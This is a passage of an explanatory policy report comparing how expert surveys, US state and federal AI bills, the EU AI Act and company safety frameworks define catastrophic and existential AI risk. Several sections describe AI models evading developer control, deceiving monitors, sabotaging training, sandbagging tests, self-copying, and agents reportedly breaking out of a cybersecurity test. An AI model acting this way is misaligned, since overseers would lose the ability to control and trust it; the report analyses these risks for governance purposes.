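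We can't tell from the table whether the experts became more worried between 2022 and 2026. An expert who was unsure how fast AI would progress would presumably give an overall figure between the slow and rapid ones. For 2100 that would be between 2% and 10%, below the 12% from 2022, and for 2030 it could be higher or lower than 0.35%. The definition stayed the same, but the panels contained different people, the earlier one had only 30 AI experts, and the conditions attached to the question changed, so any trend is uncertain. The published summary of the 2026 forecasts has no figure for extinction.

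A more alarming result uses a lower line. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of them, the experts judged a catastrophic outcome more than 10% likely within five years if people carried on as usual. The paper calls an outcome catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A wave of fraud or a bad cyberattack could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone. The result is compatible with the tournament experts' estimate of 0.35% for 2030, because that estimate was for a catastrophe that killed about 800 million people.

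The AI Impacts survey offers a cleaner comparison, though over a shorter period. Grace and colleagues asked the first two versions of their question in both 2022 and 2023. The median probabilities of disaster stayed at 5% and 10%, even though the surveyed researchers' forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

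### How reliable are the numbers?

People are bad at expressing very small probabilities. During the tournament project, the researchers also surveyed two groups of college graduates about the risk from AI. One group gave percentages. The other first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

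That is a far bigger effect than moving the line from catastrophe to extinction. Grace doubts that this effect explains the AI researchers' answers. She argues that someone who meant one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that the researchers who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. Her first point is persuasive for the middle of the range, but less so for the superforecasters' 0.0001% for extinction by 2030, because hardly anyone has practice in telling a one in a million chance from a one in ten million chance.

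The forecasts are also hard to check. By 2025, only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with those answers. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI. A system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their forecasts of long-run risk.

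Superforecasters who underestimated AI progress probably have some reason to raise their estimates. In a follow-up survey, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. The experts' estimate also rose, from 2% to 6%. Faster progress would therefore raise both groups' estimates without bringing them much closer together.

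Waiting will not do much to settle the disagreement either. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, that will favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% over the experts' 0.35% by a factor of only about 1.003. A catastrophe would favour the experts' estimate by a factor of 35. There is also no record of past extinctions to test the estimates against.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, even with payments offered for persuasive reasoning. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because a wrong forecast for 2100 would not embarrass them any time soon. Participants who worried most about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

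The estimates may also depend on who answers. According to the tournament report, as quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. According to another comment, half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange scenarios seriously.

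The audience at a 2026 Harvard event is a more extreme case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed them beforehand with a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. Changes in wording and two years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are not a random sample.

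Selection bias is a smaller problem for the AI Impacts survey, although only 15% of those invited took part. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These results are good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but not that 5% is the right number.

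The figures are most useful for comparing outcomes within one group, where the respondents' habits and biases partly cancel out. They aren't precise enough to support a distinction between 3% from one panel and 5% from another, but some decisions may not need that precision. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risk, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI. But when asked to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on such risks, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear weapons first. The institute suggests that they saw AI as the more underfunded problem, which is a judgement about current spending as well as probability.

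## Where do laws draw the line?

Legislators usually write a single outcome into a definition and attach duties to it. The three American states with general safety laws for the most advanced AI all define that outcome as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The definition can cover human extinction, but it puts extinction in the same category as a disaster the size of a bad train crash, and companies have no extra duties for extinction.

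### A federal law that mentions extinction

One American law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, defines both kinds of risk. Congress passed it in December 2022 as part of its annual defence bill. The act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Neither definition sets a numerical threshold. The act's definition of existential risk is narrower than Ord's or Greaves's because it leaves out permanent tyranny and unrecoverable collapse.

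The act requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess these risks and plan for them. RAND researchers wrote the first assessment, published in 2024, which covered AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Congress could leave the terms vague because the act requires nothing of companies and nobody has to prove in court that an event would end humanity.

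### California's two attempts

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to build in a way to shut their models down completely, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from conduct by a lightly supervised AI system that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill gave no figure for mass casualties. It also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, which a court might have read to include a permanent loss of control.

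Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it singled out models by their cost and computing power and ignored how people used them. He then set up a working group, and its report led to Senate Bill 53, which he signed in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, contains the full definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

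- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, and risks from lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

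An early version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people. Lowering it to more than 50 broadened the definition, but most of the other changes weakened the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted smaller companies from several duties. A fall in share prices does not count as damage, so an AI system could cause a stock market crash without coming near the $1 billion threshold.

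Computing power and revenue, not the figure of 50, determine which companies the law covers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework even if they believe their models are harmless. The definition of catastrophic risk determines what the framework must address: which dangerous abilities the company tests for, what it does when it finds them, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The company must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model and may not make materially false statements about the risk.

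The threshold for reporting an incident is much lower. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is hurt, it must tell the state's emergency office within 15 days. Even if nobody is hurt, the developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its monitoring, when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

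New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. A 2026 amendment replaced most of this with California's template. Illinois followed in July 2026, and its bill text repeats California's definition almost word for word. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions "virtually identical" and describes the result as a de facto national standard. Of the three states, only Illinois requires annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

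The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no casualty figure. The term covers significant effects of the most capable general-purpose models on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, provided those effects can spread widely. The code of practice that accompanies the act names four such risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code must also look for other systemic risks, and should consider, among other things, whether the damage would be hard or impossible to reverse.

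European law therefore treats the permanence of harm as one factor among several and attaches no separate duty to it. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but a single death is enough to meet the definition.

The table compares these laws. The last row covers a draft bill by the AI company Anthropic that would use California's figures for a different purpose.

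| Law or bill | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Causes covered | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (2022) | No figure | No figure | Any | Government must assess the risks and plan for them |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Weapons, attacks on infrastructure, crimes by AI, comparably grave harms | No release if the risk is unreasonable; shutdown capability; audits |
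| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, evading control | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports; fines up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act (amended 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Same as California | Similar duties; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Same as California | Same as New York, plus annual audits |
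| EU AI Act and code of practice | No figure | No figure | Four named risks, plus others that companies identify | Testing, mitigation, incident reports; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, evading control | A court may block the model if the risk is imminent |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million under European law, but at most $1 million for a violation in California.

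### Why count deaths?

The usual legal reason is that companies should know in advance what the law requires of them, and courts should be able to tell whether they complied. California's SB 53, for example, requires a state department to review each year which models and developers the law should cover. The department must consider whether a company could work out beforehand that it was covered, and whether outsiders could check.

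Deaths and dollar losses suit that approach much better than permanence does. A judge who had to decide whether a model posed an existential risk might hear experts whose estimates were as far apart as Ord's and Fodor's, and would have no past case to help. If the company lost, it could reasonably complain that it had not been told which estimate to rely on.

This explanation only goes so far, because SB 53 is mostly about risks that have not yet materialised. If the state accused a developer of lying about a catastrophic risk, the court would have to decide, before any deaths had occurred, whether more than 50 were foreseeable and whether the risk was "material". The law specifies how many deaths the disaster must involve but attaches no probability to "material", which leaves open the harder question of likelihood. Predicting that an AI system will help someone kill more than 50 people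 is not obviously easier than predicting that it will resist being shut down.

Europe's law also shows that a definition does not need figures. The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and a specialist regulator can ask for more evidence, issue guidance and revise its position as the technology develops. American states rely more on an attorney general suing over a fixed text, so a vague definition is riskier there for both the state and the company.

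Politics probably shaped the thresholds as much as legal theory did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), describes them as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and industry, which wanted them higher. People worried about extinction would not want a law that covered only extinction. A threshold of 50 deaths also covers anything deadlier, and evidence that a model could help kill 50 people may be the first sign that it could help kill millions.

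A single threshold does not distinguish between the harms above it. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of contributing to an incident that kills 60 people, and another has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The expected deaths are 0.6 and 80 million. If both chances count as material, both models pose a "catastrophic risk", and the same duties apply. SB 53 allows companies to set several tiers of threshold in their frameworks but doesn't require them to. Its opening findings mention care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but such findings create no duty. The annual review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the threshold of 50 people will probably stay until legislators decide to revisit it.

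### What "a single incident" leaves out

SB 53 does not define "incident". Suppose an AI system carries out ten cyberattacks on hospitals, each of which kills 40 people. If a court treats the attacks as one incident, the 400 deaths are far above the threshold, but if it treats them as ten, none reaches it. Similarly, if a system stole $2,000 from each of a million people, a court could count one $2 billion fraud or a million small thefts. SB 1047 referred to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", so California's legislators had broader wording available.

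A limit like the single-incident rule is useful because without one, almost any popular product could count as catastrophic, and the special duties for extreme risks would become general product regulation. For example, a product with a billion users, each with a one in ten million chance per year of dying because of it, would contribute to about 100 deaths a year. But the rule also excludes slow processes, such as the accumulating harms Kasirzadeh describes, except perhaps for the final shock.

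The list of causes excludes more harm than the incident rule does. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If criminals directed an AI system at every stage of an attack on a power grid and hundreds of people died, the harm would apparently fall outside the definition. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack.

California's definition of a catastrophe also leaves out most accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The insurer Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. An AI system that made a similar mistake while working as instructed would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded anyone's control. An accident in critical infrastructure, which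 the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel saw as a leading danger, could therefore kill well over 50 people without meeting the definition.

A bloodless coup carried out with obedient AI systems could lead to a permanent dictatorship, but it would probably also fall outside the state laws' definition of "catastrophic risk." It might cause too few deaths and too little property damage to qualify, and the systems would be following their users' orders, not evading their control. If the plotters already ran the federal government and stayed within the law as they rewrote it, the exclusion for lawful federal activity would apply.

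Loss of control is closer to being covered, since evading control is one of the listed causes. But the developer must be able to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model that copied itself beyond anyone's reach and did nothing visible for a year might be an emergency, even though no one could say what harm it would do. The duty to report deception is more useful in such a case than the definition of catastrophe, because it doesn't depend on the number of casualties.

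### Anthropic's draft and the power to block a model

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment of a model to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

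Anthropic took the figures in its draft from California's SB 53, but uses them for a different purpose. In SB 53, they describe the risks a company must consider and write about publicly. A company can meet this requirement by publishing a document, so it may be reasonable to cover even fairly remote risks. In Anthropic's draft, the figures are part of what the government must prove before it can stop a model. The draft also requires the risk to be "imminent", which is much harder to show than the "material" risk in SB 53.

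Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 10% chance of escaping control within a year, and an escape has a 20% chance of leading to mass deaths. Any sensible safety framework would discuss the combined 2% chance. But a judge could reasonably doubt that a 2% chance spread over a year is imminent, and decline to block the model. By the time the deaths were imminent, the model might already have escaped, and a court order against its developer would then achieve nothing.

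Hashim (2026) sets out the critics' other objections in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for an order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security, failures to contain a model, and AI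 systems that automate AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the company's answer, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. Cimino said the threshold came directly from California law and would neither excuse companies from liability nor limit the government's other powers. He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He argued that the power to block a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He said they should still be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent dangers in workplaces or from chemicals. He promised to revise the parts of the draft that override state law.

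The workplace comparison helps Anthropic less than it seems to. American workplace law allows a court to act when conditions could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before ordinary enforcement could remove the danger. Inspectors need only show such a danger to one worker, for example in an unsafe trench, not that 50 people might die. Mowshowitz notes that they can also obtain a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He also objects that these are ordinary dangers in which a court can weigh harms against benefits, whereas AI may involve "mistakes that cannot be undone".

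No single standard of proof can suit both an incident that kills 51 people and one that causes human extinction, as some invented figures show. Suppose that blocking a model for three months costs $5 billion, and that the government values each life at $10 million. The deaths of 51 people would cost $510 million, so on this arithmetic the block would not be worthwhile even if the deaths were certain without it. Extinction would cost $80,000 trillion, counting only people alive today, so the block would be worthwhile if it removed even a 1 in 16 million chance of extinction.

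But a standard as low as 1 in 16 million would also be dangerous. No developer could prove that its model was safer than that, so an official with a grudge could stop any model by claiming that it risked extinction. Anthropic's fear of abuse has some basis. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to stop a model first and argue about it later. He says it has already done so in practice with Anthropic's Fable 5, in a "terrible ad hoc fashion" that damaged relations with American allies. He would prefer a formal power that could be challenged quickly in court.

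A short halt on modest evidence, followed by a prompt hearing that requires stronger evidence, seems the better design for harm that might be permanent. It would limit the damage both from halting a safe model and from acting too late on a dangerous one. It would also address the draft's main weakness, which is the word "imminent" more than the threshold of 50 deaths. Lowering the threshold to five would barely help officials worried about a model that might escape next year, because they would still have to show that the harm was imminent.

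In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluator METR described in an investigation the following month. Mowshowitz cites the attack in arguing that complaints about high thresholds were right. An attack like that can reveal a good deal about whether developers can control their systems, even if it injures no one. Under Anthropic's draft, the attack would help the government's case only if it showed that something far worse was about to happen.

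### Three bills in Congress

Advocates have used the word "existential" with Congress mainly to argue for legislation. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. None of these requests depends on whether a harm counts as existential, which may be why groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund both signed the letter.

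By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. This is a considerable change from the summer, when a draft that led to one of the bills would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

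That bill is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. It relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent evaluators but would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

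The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft, sponsored by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people.

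Requiring a licence shifts the burden of proof from the government to the developer. Anthropic's draft allows a model to be released unless the government persuades a court that disaster is imminent, whereas MONITOR requires approval first, so uncertainty counts against release. Licensing suits irreversible harm better, provided the regulator knows what to look for, but it also gives officials more power over every ordinary release.

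In comparing the three bills, Hashim and colleagues mention no separate category for existential or irreversible harm. The closest provision, in the SAFE AI Act, would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. They think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

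Such a rule could reduce the risk of a permanent loss of control without anyone having to prove that a loss would be permanent. Regulators can check how much of a company's research people still supervise. SB 1047's shutdown requirement was similar, since testing whether a switch works is easier than predicting what would happen without one. But these rules depend on someone choosing the right things to measure. For example, a company could keep a person officially in charge while AI made all the decisions.

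Timing is another problem for the SAFE AI Act. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, but emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes those powers as being for stopping models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". So for the first 18 months, the government's main new power would be the one least suited to a danger that builds slowly and can't be undone.

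## How do AI companies' definitions shape what they test?

American state laws require the largest AI companies to publish safety frameworks, but mostly leave each company to decide which dangerous abilities to test for. Each company starts from a definition of the harm it wants to prevent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind define that harm differently, and OpenAI published three definitions between December 2023 and May 2026.

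### Five definitions

OpenAI's first definition of catastrophic risk, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), covered any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill "many individuals". The definition "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk".

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses "severe harm" instead, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition no longer mentions existential risk. It would still cover extinction, but not a permanent takeover that killed nobody and left the economy running. OpenAI said it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

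The third definition, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), sets a much lower bar because OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code of practice. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and the dollar threshold in that framework is more than a hundred times higher.

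Anthropic keeps the legal figures out of its main policy and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, "catastrophic risk" generally refers to the most severe harms AI could do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two levels of harm, "severe" and a lower one, "significant", but gives no figures for either.

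| Framework | Term | People harmed | Damage | Areas with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Catastrophic risk | "Many" | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomy |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
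| OpenAI, 2026 (legal) | Systemic risk | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Severe harm | No figure | No figure | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |

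Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, while the other two companies' policies do. This may follow from its definition, since few cyberattacks would destabilise the whole world. Anthropic can still test for cyber abilities outside the policy, but the policy doesn't tie any safeguards to them.

### What OpenAI stopped tracking

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets out how a definition of harm determines what the company tests. An area of ability becomes a "tracked category", which OpenAI measures before releasing major models, only if the risk meets five criteria:

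- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would reach the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in the definition.
- **Net new:** people could not already do the same thing with the tools of, say, 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible could put it right.

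In 2023 OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category. The top level was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, and OpenAI described such a model as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". In 2025 it dropped the category because persuasion did not fit its criteria.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from watching for the extreme ability that OpenAI itself had described. He seems right, because a model that could talk almost anyone into anything would be very useful to someone who wanted to take over a country without bloodshed, and the definition of severe harm could miss such a takeover.

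OpenAI has since returned to the subject because the code of practice under European law covers harmful manipulation. Its governance framework now includes manipulation but defines no levels of ability for it. OpenAI thinks monitoring a model after release is a better response than testing it beforehand. Google DeepMind sets a threshold for manipulation but calls it exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach the threshold, partly because the harm would come slowly and people could defend themselves.

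OpenAI also moved several abilities related to loss of control into "research categories". These include a model's ability to act for long periods without direction, survive and copy itself, undermine safeguards, and sandbag (deliberately do badly in tests). OpenAI studies these abilities and may add requirements when it finds them, but they have no thresholds of their own. A threshold that nobody knows how to measure would be hard to enforce, but requiring risks to be measurable favours familiar dangers over unfamiliar ones such as a permanent loss of control.

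The fifth criterion creates a different problem for slow harms. If people are gradually losing control of their institutions but could still take it back, the harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable, so it doesn't meet the criterion. Once the harm is irremediable, tracking it will be of little use.

### From a harm to a safeguard

Google DeepMind gives the fullest account of how a company gets from a level of harm to a test and then to a safeguard. Simplified a little, the process has five steps:

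1. **Harm.** The company decides which outcomes are bad enough to plan for.
2. **Threat scenario.** Its staff work out the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to such an outcome, such as helping a terrorist who lacks expertise.
3. **Capability threshold.** They identify the minimum abilities a model would need to play its part in the scenario.
4. **Evaluation.** They test how close a model is to the threshold. An alert level slightly below it allows for progress before the next full assessment.
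5. **Safeguard.** If the model is close enough, they add protections, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Choosing a different harm at the first step changes all the later steps. If the harm is 50 deaths, the scenario might be one person with a toxic chemical, and a test could check whether the model gives a beginner usable help. If the harm is a pandemic, the scenario might be a skilled team with a new disease, and the test has to be much harder. If the harm is extinction, the scenario must also explain how the attack reaches isolated survivors. RAND's researchers thought an AI would need to keep operating after the people who maintain it were gone, but none of the three companies has set a threshold for an AI's ability to run power grids and chip factories without people.

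The later steps also depend on judgement. A test can understate a model's abilities unless the testers try hard to bring them out, a process called elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on elicitation in only seven companies' policies, compared with twelve for accountability. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that it was very unclear how much assurance about safeguards OpenAI would accept as enough.

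### Biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic already applies safeguards for this level, including software that screens conversations, controls on who can use the model without that screening, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security against theft.

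Anthropic's highest biological threshold covers "novel" weapons whose consequences could be "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. That is 300,000 times California's figure of 50, and more than the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic clearly counted as a global catastrophe. But humanity recovered from the pandemic, so the harm that defines this threshold is well short of existential.

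The threat scenario is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The team's main obstacle is that only a few hundred people in the world have the expertise to design such a weapon and see it through to release. A model therefore reaches the capability threshold if the team could use it in place of one of those specialists.

Since 2024, Anthropic has preferred to make an overall case about how far a model is from a threshold instead of naming a fixed test, because fixed tests go out of date quickly. For the lower threshold, researchers can compare science graduates who have the model's help with others who don't. This is harder for the upper threshold, because there are few specialists to compare the model with and evaluators should not build a weapon to check whether its design works. Evaluations of greater harms therefore have to rely more on testing parts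 of the task and on expert opinion.

The safeguards are also less definite at the upper threshold. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to share ideas for early detection with governments. It recommends that the industry as a whole go much further, with developers making a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get round the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this on its own, because less careful competitors might overtake it.

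According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Under the current policy, it promises to delay its most capable models only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. A company can therefore adopt a very severe definition of catastrophe and still promise to do less when a model approaches it.

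On paper, OpenAI's response is firmer. Its "Critical" biological threshold covers a model that helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or that can make a biological weapon from start to finish without human involvement. OpenAI associates this threshold with millions of deaths. Its 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Neither company has a higher level for a disease that might kill nearly everyone.

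A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it helps attackers enough to add "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm could in principle account for the difference between catastrophic and existential harm. A model that raises by 10 percentage points the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people adds 1,000 expected deaths, and so does a model that raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 8 million. But nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of extinction, and outsiders can't check whether a harm is "severe" because the company has given no figure for it.

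### Misalignment

Anthropic's threshold for misalignment is more unusual because it covers AI systems whose sabotage could bring about "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", even if no disaster happens at the time of the sabotage.

"Irreversibly" here describes the odds. Suppose an act of sabotage permanently raises the chance of a disaster that would kill 800 million people from 1% to 3%. The sabotage adds 16 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of COVID-19, but causes no immediate deaths or damage. Greaves's formula would count this as a loss of expected value. A count of deaths and damage from one incident would miss it unless the disaster happened, and perhaps even then, if nobody traced the disaster back to the sabotage.

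Anthropic's main near-term scenario takes place inside AI companies. A model that writes much of a company's code could interfere with the training of the company's next models, or with the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. The threshold requires that people rely on the model heavily and give it wide access to sensitive assets, and that the model have a moderate capacity for acting on its own and for subterfuge. The same model could therefore be past the threshold at a company that lets it run experiments unsupervised, and below it at one that uses it to summarise documents.

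The evaluation has to cover both ability and inclination. Staff can test whether a model can sabotage work unnoticed, and look for signs that it tends to deceive people. But a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over, and Anthropic expects AI systems to get better at detecting and manipulating tests. It suggests three safeguards: restricting what models can access, reviewing their code and monitoring what they do.

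This kind of evidence is already getting harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force for automating AI research. But it said that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that its precautions would not depend entirely on that judgement.

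A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for "stealth and situational awareness" when it understands its surroundings and evades basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". The company classes this among its thresholds for significant but not severe harm. Undermining human control is an odd thing to put in the lesser class, because the eventual harm could be far greater than the damage visible at first. The classification is defensible if the threshold is meant as an early warning, and the company does have stricter thresholds for AI that speeds up or automates AI research.

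In its governance framework, OpenAI describes three tiers for loss of control and calls them exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. At the highest tier, a model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is evading control. OpenAI would therefore need evidence beyond monitoring to establish whether such a model was under control.

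### Can a lower line stand in for the upper one?

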